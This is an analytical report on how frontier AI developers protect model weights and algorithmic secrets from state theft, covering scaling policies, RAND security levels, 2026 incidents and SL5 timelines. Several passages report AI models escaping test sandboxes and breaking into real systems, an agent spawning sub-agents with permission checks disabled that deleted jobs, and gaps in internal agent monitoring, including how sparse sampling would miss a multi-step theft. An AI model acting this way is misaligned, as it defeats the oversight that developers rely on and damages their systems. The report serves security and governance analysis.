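Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to maintaining ASL-3 protections, but stronger security against states is now an industry recommendation.

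That recommendation applies when AI can replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, if better algorithms and more computing are together worth a ninefold increase in computing power in a normal year, the gain at double the pace would be 81-fold. Developers should then make a strong argument that theft, even by thieves with the backing of a top state, won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. According to the policy, this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

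Anthropic's own plans for that stage are less specific, and they do not commit the company to having SL4 in place by the time it reaches the threshold. The company will fund ambitious research into protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, keep central logs of all critical AI development so that AI systems can search them for threats, and publish reports on the risks, with outside review.

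Anthropic makes an exception if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development as needed to make a strong safety argument along the lines of its recommendations. This commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If inadequate security lets a rival steal the weights, the commitment may end once Anthropic finds out. Anthropic separately promises to match its competitors if all of them have strong safety measures.

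### Why Anthropic changed it

The company's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops to improve its protections while others carry on, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the one that stopped loses influence and the ability to study the best models.

This reasoning is somewhat persuasive when applied to security. Suppose the leading American company reaches SL5 while a competitor one month behind stays at SL2. A foreign intelligence service could steal the competitor's weights and be one month behind the leader. If the plan is to preserve a national lead, the weakest protection among the companies near the frontier matters more than the strongest. But this is also a good argument for common rules, and until those exist, each company that improves its security leaves attackers with fewer easy targets.

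*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, assesses the February 2026 version that introduced this split. Both work with GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but speak for themselves. They point out that the old policy was already conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor reached the same thresholds without similar protections. The change is still important because Anthropic used to start from strong protection and could weaken it if others' protections lagged, whereas it now starts from weaker protection and strengthens it if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

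Anthropic reportedly argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, said that even ASL-3 had taken a great deal of effort and that SL5 wasn't currently possible.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They think an honest policy is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep, and they value the new reports and public safety goals. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work.

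Someone relying on a lead loses more than the overall verdict suggests. The public can learn from a report that the weights are poorly protected, but the report doesn't make the weights harder to steal.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. The February 2025 version recommended SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI progress, and SL4 for models that can, at a comparable cost, fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. These recommendations were for the whole field, because one developer's security does much less good if others don't match it. The company said its own adoption of the framework might depend on what other developers did.

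OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets its own security standards for models with "High" and "Critical" capability and names no RAND level. For AI research, a model is High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

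OpenAI hadn't specified the safeguards for Critical models, but said it would halt further development until it had. That is a stronger response than most plans offer, but OpenAI could quickly lose any lead it had if the safeguards required new buildings or hardware. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards.

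### Whether SL4 is enough

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend roughly SL4 security for models that automate AI research. Those are the models a rival state would most want to steal, and SL4 is not designed to stop OC5 operations.

Anthropic's recommendation of "roughly" SL4 security is also hard to reconcile with its own goal, which is a strong argument that even a team backed by a top state couldn't use stolen weights to make a catastrophe much more likely. A developer at SL4 could make that argument only if it also showed that no such state would give the theft top priority, or that the stolen model wouldn't help much. "Roughly" leaves some room for stronger security, but a company could easily treat SL4 as the target.

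There is still a good case for SL4. A developer at SL4 would force a state to use one of its few OC5 operations, and would keep out nearly everyone else. The developer would also have done much of the work needed for SL5.

The value of each step up in security level depends on how likely a top-priority operation is. Suppose, for illustration, that SL3, SL4 and SL5 have a 40, 90 and 98 per cent chance of surviving a year of ordinary state attacks, and a 5, 20 and 70 per cent chance against a top-priority operation. The table combines the two sets of chances.

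| Chance that a state makes the theft a top priority | Weights stay safe at SL3 | At SL4 | At SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 83% | 95% |
| 30% | 30% | 69% | 90% |
| 80% | 12% | 34% | 76% |

With these numbers, the step from SL3 to SL4 does more good than the step to SL5 unless the chance of a top-priority operation is above about 55 per cent. SL4 is therefore a sensible goal while a developer's models are useful but not yet decisive, but a poor final goal once they are about to automate AI research, because such an operation is most likely then.

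An international agreement could also make SL4 more reasonable. Anthropic's recommendation bases the required level on the strongest attacker outside a credible safety regime, whose members don't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If China and the United States both belonged, the remaining attackers would be weaker. But a member could still cheat, so AI 2040's Plan A keeps the weights secure against states even with an agreement in force.

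### The plans side by side

In this table, Greenblatt's security levels come from his separate argument about when developers need SL5.

| Plan or policy | Weights | Algorithmic secrets | AI capability at which it applies | Date | If the protection isn't ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast for AI 2027 | WSL5 | SSL5 | AI that does most AI research | About the end of 2027 for weights; 2028 for secrets | China steals a model and narrows the gap |
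| Greenblatt | SL5 | SL5, soon after the weights | Tenfold speed-up of AI research | None given | The developer may have to fall back on a plan with a shorter lead |
| Hobbhahn | SL4 or higher | Protected, but no separate level named | AI that can replace a top researcher | About 2027 | He expects a catastrophe by default |
| AI 2040, Plan A | Secure against states; no level named | Mostly public | AI that matches top human experts | None given | Secret projects speed up and misuse becomes easier |
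| Anthropic, 2025 | At least ASL-4 | No level named | Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | None given | Pause, unless competitors lack similar protection |
| Anthropic, 2026: own commitment | ASL-3, plus research into stronger security | No level named | Current models onwards | In force | Report the risks and explain any decision to proceed |
| Anthropic, 2026: advice to the industry | Roughly SL4 | No level named | AI that replaces a company's researchers or doubles the pace of progress | None given | Anthropic itself delays only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead |
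| Google DeepMind, 2025 | SL4 | No level named | AI that can automate any of its AI research teams | None given | The response may depend on what other developers do |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Its own Critical standard, not yet specified; no RAND level named | No level named | AI that fully automates AI research | None given | Halt further development |

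## How well developers are protected in late 2026

Most published plans that name a RAND security level call for SL4 or SL5 by the time AI can automate AI research. In December 2026, the two leading American developers are at about SL3 at best. That is probably enough to keep out criminals, but a capable intelligence agency would have a good chance of stealing their weights.

### The December assessments

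On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers far too low against China (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do much more and should be required to (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity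 Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact grade, since an outsider can easily miss both undisclosed defences and weaknesses in the company's defences. But the objection does little to rebut the main finding, because Anthropic itself says it doesn't meet the standard needed against sophisticated state attackers.

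Other outside estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, puts frontier companies in general at roughly SL3. In his security forecast for AI 2027, Dean predicted that the leading companies would reach that level during 2026, so they are about where he expected.

Even a company that fully meets SL3 is prepared only for OC3 attackers, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. China would therefore have a good chance of stealing the weights even if the theft weren't one of its few top priorities. At today's level of protection, the argument for early security barely depends on its premise that a rival will give the theft that priority.

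The reviews graded the protection of weights. RAND's levels for algorithmic secrets build on its levels for weights, so a company that falls short of WSL3 also falls short of ISL3. If the reviews are right that a company is just below WSL3, it is at ISL2 at best, and ISL2 is not designed to stop an employee who sets out to steal the company's methods.

### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its current protections for weights, called ASL-3, to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

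Companies rarely exaggerate their own weaknesses, so this is strong evidence about Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about the other companies, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and has an incentive not to look worse than they do. However, Rosen's assessment of OpenAI supports the same conclusion.

Weak protection against insiders may be one reason for the low grade. RAND expects a company at SL3 to stop an ordinary insider, but the 2025 version of Anthropic's standard excluded threats from employees with access to the relevant systems. If that exclusion still applies, Anthropic falls short of SL3 however good its network security is.

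Anthropic lists ten controls in the August report, including caps on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, physical security keys, and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. These are sensible measures, and several resemble what RAND recommends for SL3. But Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. A bandwidth cap that exempts one busy storage service, for example, would protect the weights much less than a cap with no exemption, and readers of the public version can't tell which kind Anthropic has.

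Anthropic also expects protection to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding data centres from suppliers whose security varies. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. As the company makes it harder to misuse or distil its models through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3's purpose as making models harder to use for catastrophic harm and their weights harder to steal. Anthropic did not design it mainly to stop theft by a rival government. The summary of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists controls against theft under chemical and biological weapons, but under automated research it lists only monitoring of the models' research abilities and checks for dangerous goals.

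Anthropic has built a model that a rival would want. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses "Model 2", which the company uses internally and doesn't plan to release. On a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. On a broader capability index, it was only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5, though thezvi suspects the index understates how useful Model 2 is inside the company.

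The August report describes the situation on 15 July, and no outside body reviewed it before publication. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that helps oversee the company, could have requested a review but didn't.

### The hardening campaign

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, says that Anthropic began a company-wide security campaign in early April because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were running AI agents on a scale that its older monitoring couldn't handle.

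The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify one another's identity, and retired old infrastructure. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

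These changes probably made Anthropic much harder to steal from. They also imply that, until spring 2026, at least some clusters let data out unless a rule blocked it. The campaign was Anthropic's biggest security effort, and Mythos Preview justified it, but the company was already training that model in February, about two months before the campaign began.

The campaign didn't bring state attackers into scope either. Most teams had finished by the end of the period the August report covers, and Anthropic still wrote that neither it nor anyone else met that standard.

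### AI agents inside the company

Developers now also have to guard against their own models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. An outside company had set up the tests and left the internet connection open by mistake. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that its models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment.

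None of these models took weights, and Anthropic says its internal security played no part in the July incidents. But a model that can break out of a test could also help remove data from a data centre.

Anthropic's monitoring had large gaps when the company wrote the August report. Its more thorough monitor processed, at some point, about half of the text that its common agent tools handled. The company checked 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. If it sampled each action independently, an agent that needed 100 actions to steal something would have had an 18 per cent chance of having at least one of them checked. A staff member from METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The company says it has since extended monitoring to most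 other internal use of agents.

In one incident, an employee whom the monitoring system did not cover gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. An agent that had quietly copied files might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

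### What other developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. Developers can leave out details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets, so the frameworks are more useful for learning a company's goals than for checking its defences.

In a 2024 post about its research infrastructure, OpenAI said it required several people to approve sensitive access, controlled outgoing traffic, and had internal and external testers regularly attack its systems. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had gone further after DeepSeek's rise by keeping some technology on offline computers, scanning fingerprints at office doors, and blocking unapproved internet connections. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss the project in shared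 offices only with colleagues who were also working on it. This compartmentalisation resembles part of ISL3.

Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND security levels for future models, but this doesn't mean the company has reached them. Google has more experience defending against state hackers than most developers. In January 2010 it disclosed that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property, and it then redesigned its internal network so that being inside the office no longer gives a computer special trust.

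In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to restrict access to any model with critical risks and to guard it against theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The words "commercially practicable" give Meta wide discretion over how much protection to provide. xAI says in its framework from the same year that its security can stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. If that is true, xAI is near SL3, but it doesn't claim that it can stop states.

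Chinese developers have less to protect because they publish many of their weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced open-weight models, which researchers credit with narrowing its gap with the United States. These companies still have unreleased models and private methods, and their record on ordinary security is mixed. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. Two months later, news outlets reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel to protect its secrets.

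Chinese companies' security matters even to a plan meant to protect only American weights. If a Chinese company received a stolen American model and kept it on badly protected servers, thieves from other countries could steal it from those servers.

### Known incidents

| Company and date | Who got in | What they reached | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding, a software engineer | Thousands of pages about AI chips and data-centre software | The charges did not concern model weights |
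| OpenAI, 2023 | An outside hacker | Staff discussions of the company's technology | The hacker didn't reach the systems that hold and train models |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Contractors at data-labelling firms | Use of Mythos Preview for about two weeks | No access to weights or customer data |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Bug hunters using Claude | ChatGPT | The attack was part of a bug-hunting programme |
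| Anthropic, October 2026 | Cathedral, a security startup | Salary records, internal messages and some customer details | Anthropic says weights, source code and conversations stayed safe |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | An engineer, who pleaded not guilty | Allegedly, an executive conference room | OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights |

Ding's case is the only one in the table in which a court has found that someone stole secrets for China's benefit. According to American prosecutors, Ding copied text from Google's internal files into a notes app on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which avoided immediate detection. The uploads began in May 2022 and continued for about a year, while Ding was working with Chinese technology companies. During a trip Ding took to China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make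 it look as if Ding was at work. Google didn't find the main uploads until around the end of 2023. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

This was a simple theft from a company with excellent security engineers. Ding needed only an ordinary work laptop and didn't have to exploit any unknown software flaws. The stolen documents described the hardware and software that Google uses to run large AI systems, which would be useful to a country trying to build its own chips and data centres.

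In 2023, a single outside hacker obtained some of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets by reading an internal forum where employees discussed new technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, more than a year after OpenAI's executives had told staff and the board. The executives hadn't told the public because the hacker had taken no customer data, and hadn't told the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

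In the April 2026 incident, contractors exploited a flaw in a platform that collects training data and obtained a key to several of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use a model that the company considered too dangerous for general release but couldn't copy it. They could in principle have saved its answers and used them for distillation. The case shows that a developer's security depends partly on other firms' software and staff.

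Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes the September attack on OpenAI as the latest in a series of breaches. The attack was probably the break-in by the security firm Hacktron that CBS News covered the same month. Bug hunters look for flaws so that a company can fix them, so a successful attack is partly a sign that the bug-hunting programme is working. Their success with the help of a competitor's AI model is still worrying, because attackers with worse intentions can use AI too.

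Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours, according to eSecurity Planet. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the danger and broken the rules of its bug-hunting programme, while Cathedral said it had followed normal research standards. The intrusion came after the spring hardening campaign. Although companies don't keep weights in their business systems, internal messages can contain algorithmic secrets, and salary records would help a foreign recruiter find employees who might accept money.

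TechSpot reported that the OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recording device in a conference room that executives used. A court has yet to decide whether this is true. If it is, the method closely matches one that RAND added when it studied algorithmic secrets.

None of these six cases involved the theft of frontier weights, and most of the information at risk was about technology, business or people. This fits the view that weights are easier to protect than secrets. But the cases are limited evidence of how well the weights would withstand a serious attempt to steal them, because nearly all the attackers were weak compared with an OC4 operation, and several were contractors or researchers who weren't trying to steal a model.

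Weights of less advanced models have leaked without a break-in, because developers had shared copies with outsiders. In early 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online. In January 2024, according to the chief executive of the French company Mistral, an employee of an early customer leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

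### Stronger attackers and a new motive

On the same day as the Financial Times report, The New York Times reported that suspected Chinese hackers had broken into several American government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. They reportedly used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and can move quickly from one organisation to the next. Reuters could not verify this report either, and China has denied similar allegations in the past.

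If the report is right, it is bad news for AI companies for two reasons. Intelligence agencies have defended themselves against foreign states for decades, and their defences still failed. A tool that does the work of many skilled people could also let a small team attack like a much larger one, so defences that were once adequate against a group with an OC3 budget might no longer stop one.

States also have a new reason to attack developers. In early December 2026, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Even a government that doubts superintelligence will ever exist would want discoveries that could help it read other countries' secrets. Faisal notes that an adversary with the same discoveries, whether stolen or its own, could in theory unlock large amounts of Western data, and that adversaries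 are already storing encrypted messages to read later.

This threat is greater for algorithmic secrets than for weights, because a mathematical method for breaking a code might fit in a short document. Intelligence agencies therefore now have a strong new reason to steal algorithmic secrets, which developers protect less well than weights.

### Whether anyone would notice a theft

No theft of frontier weights is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. Most of the attacks by top state actors known to RAND's experts never became public, and those experts know only about attacks that were detected.

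Developers have also missed large problems in their own systems. During one set of tests, Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, according to thezvi, and Anthropic found the three break-ins among them only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's disclosure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters were off for contractors for 11 months. The setting that disabled them also disabled the logs that would have recorded suspicious chats. Neither failure involved guarding weights, which Anthropic may watch more closely. But these problems went unnoticed even though nobody was hiding them, and a skilled thief would try to hide a theft.

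The lack of a publicly known theft of frontier weights is weak evidence that none has happened if most such thefts would stay secret. Suppose someone starts with a 30 per cent estimate that a state has already stolen frontier weights, and thinks the public would have heard about such a theft one time in five. Having heard of none, they should lower the estimate only to about 26 per cent. If the public would have heard four times in five, the estimate should fall to about 8 per cent.

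The behaviour of Chinese companies is somewhat better evidence. Alibaba would have had little reason to run its huge distillation campaign against Claude if it already had Claude's weights and enough chips to run them. This makes it less likely that Chinese companies were using stolen copies of the best Claude models in mid-2026. But an intelligence agency could still have stolen the weights and kept them to itself, perhaps to study them or use them for hacking.

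## How long it would take to close the gap, and at what cost

Most estimates put SL5 in 2028 or later, while AI that can take over AI research may arrive in 2027.

### Whether anyone can reach SL5

RAND (2024) judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that developers would probably need the national security community's help to put every measure in place. But RAND left out measures that needed novel research or might not be feasible, so most of the measures it included required engineering that nobody had yet done for AI.

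Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs the research group Palisade Research, is also fairly hopeful. He argues in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that security, unlike alignment, requires no new fundamental science.

Developers also lack a track record of securing models that serve the public. Nevo told AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that attackers can't extract the weights. Cryptographers, after decades of trial and error, know they can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. But a plan that includes a pause depends mainly on a model that can stay on an isolated network.

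When Greenblatt called for "state-proof" security, a critic objected that no defence could achieve it. Some of RAND's experts had made a similar objection. Greenblatt replied that he meant only an 80 to 90 per cent chance of holding out for two years. The critic still doubted that anyone could protect a file in regular use for that long.

A plan with a six-month pause needs less than two years of protection. If the risk is the same every month, a system that meets Greenblatt's standard has a 95 to 97 per cent chance of surviving the pause. Even a system with a 50 per cent chance of lasting two years would have an 84 per cent chance of surviving it. But the risk probably won't be the same every month, because an intelligence agency can spend a year and a half preparing and steal the weights in the first week of the pause.

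It would also be hard to tell whether a developer had met the standard. Ladish points out that companies normally test their defences by hiring people to attack them, but the best state teams are more skilled than any of these testers and can do things that are illegal for a private firm, such as planting spies. Nevo therefore wants American intelligence agencies and the military's cyber command to carry out mock attacks on important AI systems every quarter. If each attack had a 20 per cent chance of success, the first ten would all fail about 11 per cent of the time. A developer would need to withstand 11 attacks in a row to be 90 per cent confident that the true chance was below 20 per cent, which would take nearly three years at one attack a quarter.

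### What the time estimates assume

| Source | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ladish | Up to five years | Developers still have to do much of the research and development |
| Nevo | Two to three years | The White House leads a national programme involving several agencies |
| SL5 Task Force | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to switch on | Developers start early on everything that takes years |
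| Dean | About 12 months from WSL3 to WSL5, then three to six months more for secrets | The government makes it a top priority, and very capable AI helps |

These estimates aren't fully independent. Nevo led RAND's study, Ladish took his five years from RAND's interim report, and the others use RAND's security levels. Ladish said he didn't know whether five years was right and hoped it was too long. None of the estimates comes from experience, because nobody has secured a frontier AI data centre to this standard.

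They also have different end points. Nevo's programme would give developers and the government the means to reach SL5, but not necessarily put all of them into use. The SL5 Task Force similarly wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). That is faster than building it from scratch, but AI might be advancing very quickly by then. At ten times the normal pace, six months would bring five years of ordinary progress. A developer therefore has to choose to activate SL5 before it reaches the dangerous stage.

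Dean's estimate of 12 months is by far the shortest. He forecasts that AI systems will become better than humans at cybersecurity during 2027, and that automated research will let the company cut the number of people who know its secrets. He expects the final step, protecting algorithmic secrets, to rely mostly on superhuman AI for surveillance and security decisions. A developer that needs this protection before it has such AI can't count on that help. Using the AI this way would also require the developer to trust it with security while still trying to find out whether it is trustworthy.

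### Buildings, hardware and vetted staff

Nevo doubts that any existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. He proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run models but don't train large ones, and then full-scale construction. These steps can overlap only a little, because the pilots are supposed to reveal design mistakes before anyone spends tens of billions of dollars on full-scale sites.

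In an emergency, the pilot sites could also secure models that turn out to be dangerous after training. This may work well for a plan that includes a pause, because a developer that has stopped making its models more capable mostly needs to run the one it has, and a small site could do that years before a full-scale one was ready. However, the small site would hold fewer chips, so fewer copies of the model could work on safety.

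Securing hardware also takes years. Ladish compares what developers need with the security chips in phones, which protect secrets even when an attacker controls the rest of the phone. Phones became much more secure over five to ten years, partly because of these chips. Nevo wants the government to fund similar work for AI and to share some of its own tamper-detection technology, which it has sometimes kept to itself. Developers also buy chips in huge numbers and use them for years, so if a protection has to be built into the chip and just misses a large order, it won't help much until the next one.

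The third slow item is vetting people. According to AI Frontiers, a standard government background check can take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. Investigators might be unable to clear many of these researchers, even if they had done nothing wrong.

Nevo answers that SL5 would restrict only small groups, because most of a developer's staff don't need to read the weights directly. This answer is good for weights but weaker for algorithmic secrets, since researchers have to know the methods they work on.

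Vetting can also create a new target. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from an American government personnel database. Applicants for a clearance disclose their debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which is the information a spy needs to choose someone to blackmail. An AI company that collected the same information would have to guard it about as carefully as its methods.

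RAND generally advises developers to finish one security level before paying for the next, but a developer in a hurry should start on the slowest measures of the higher levels while still completing the lower ones. Suppose a building takes three years, hardware two and vetting one. Doing all three at once would take three years instead of six. Faster vetting would then save no time unless the building was also finished sooner.

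### When AI could automate AI research

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. That milestone is roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

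The main reason was a study of Anthropic by METR, the non-profit evaluator. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current extra speed.

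Together these figures give 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, so AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4 per cent chance.

Several methods of extending the trend give similar dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The project's full model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
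| Recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in AI's effect on research for each gain in general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods rely on recent data from Anthropic. METR's estimate is also uncertain. Depending on how hard the tests are assumed to be, the increase in speed ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.1-fold and 2.5-fold. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

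The project's forecasts have also moved a great deal in one year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in AI 2027. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that timelines hadn't changed much. The November forecast may move again in either direction, and a three-year security programme has to start before the forecasters agree.

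Greenblatt's threshold for SL5 is a tenfold speed-up, which might come soon after 2027 begins or not for years. One version of the November model assumes that AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. The extra speed (the speed-up minus one) would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every three and a third months. At that rate, it would reach 9, the level for a tenfold speed-up, in about a year. This estimate is very unreliable because it extrapolates from two uncertain points, and a chip shortage could slow the growth. The same calculation gave nearly two years using the rougher figures available in mid-2026.

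### The shortfall under an early and a late date

The early date is September 2027, one of the results in the table above, and the late date is June 2029. In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65 per cent of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. June 2029 is generous to the defenders because AI would probably automate AI research some time before superintelligence. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which could push everything later.

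The next table assumes that a serious effort starts in December 2026, except where it gives another date.

| Time needed for SL5 | SL5 ready | If AI automates research in September 2027 | If it does so in June 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean: 12 months | December 2027 | 3 months late | 18 months early |
| Nevo: two to three years | December 2028 to December 2029 | 15 to 27 months late | Between 6 months early and 6 months late |
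| SL5 Task Force: end of 2028 or 2029, plus up to six months | December 2028 to June 2030 | 15 to 33 months late | Between 6 months early and 12 months late |
| Ladish: five years from February 2024 | February 2029 | 17 months late | 4 months early |
| Ladish: five years from December 2026 | December 2031 | 51 months late | 30 months late |

If the early date is right, SL5 would arrive too late on every estimate. Even Dean's crash programme would finish three months late, though a developer could use some of its lead to delay its most dangerous model for that long. If the delay were 15 months or more, a developer with a seven-month lead would fall behind its rivals long before its defences were ready.

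Even the late date doesn't justify waiting a year to start. A two-year programme that starts in December 2026 would finish six months before that date, but one that starts a year later would finish six months after it.

These dates are for weights, and Dean expects algorithmic secrets to take longer. Lifland and colleagues think that if a developer trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and possibly the weights. Lifland's group wants companies to pause or slow down a lot, mainly because it doubts that they can align such a system in time.

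### How AI changes the attackers

RAND defines SL5 by the attackers it stops, so it requires more as attackers improve. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking test, and that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute.

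Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that these abilities followed a long trend and shouldn't have surprised anyone. The Forum's members benefit if people see their models as predictable, but the record supports him. In 2024, an AI agent found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley used AI models to find 15 unknown flaws in public software, and Google's system found about 20.

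If the trend was predictable, developers can be expected to plan for it to continue. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* cites an estimate that model performance doubles every four months. At that rate, performance would double six times during a two-year construction programme, though nobody knows exactly how that translates into hacking ability. If developers design a site to withstand the attackers of 2026, it will face much stronger ones when it opens.

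The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI each found in some current encryption in December 2026 add to the problem, because SL5 relies on encryption to protect weights on disks and on links between sites. Both companies said that the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. A developer can therefore switch methods, but equipment with an old method built in may need replacing. Switching would not protect messages that a rival has already recorded. Old weights in those recordings may no longer be very useful, but an old training method might be.

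### How AI helps the defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Meserole says AI can also write and test the fixes, sort through security alerts, and rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common memory errors. An AI developer is in an unusually good position to benefit because it has its best model before anyone else. A hospital or a water company might wait months for access and much longer to install the fixes.

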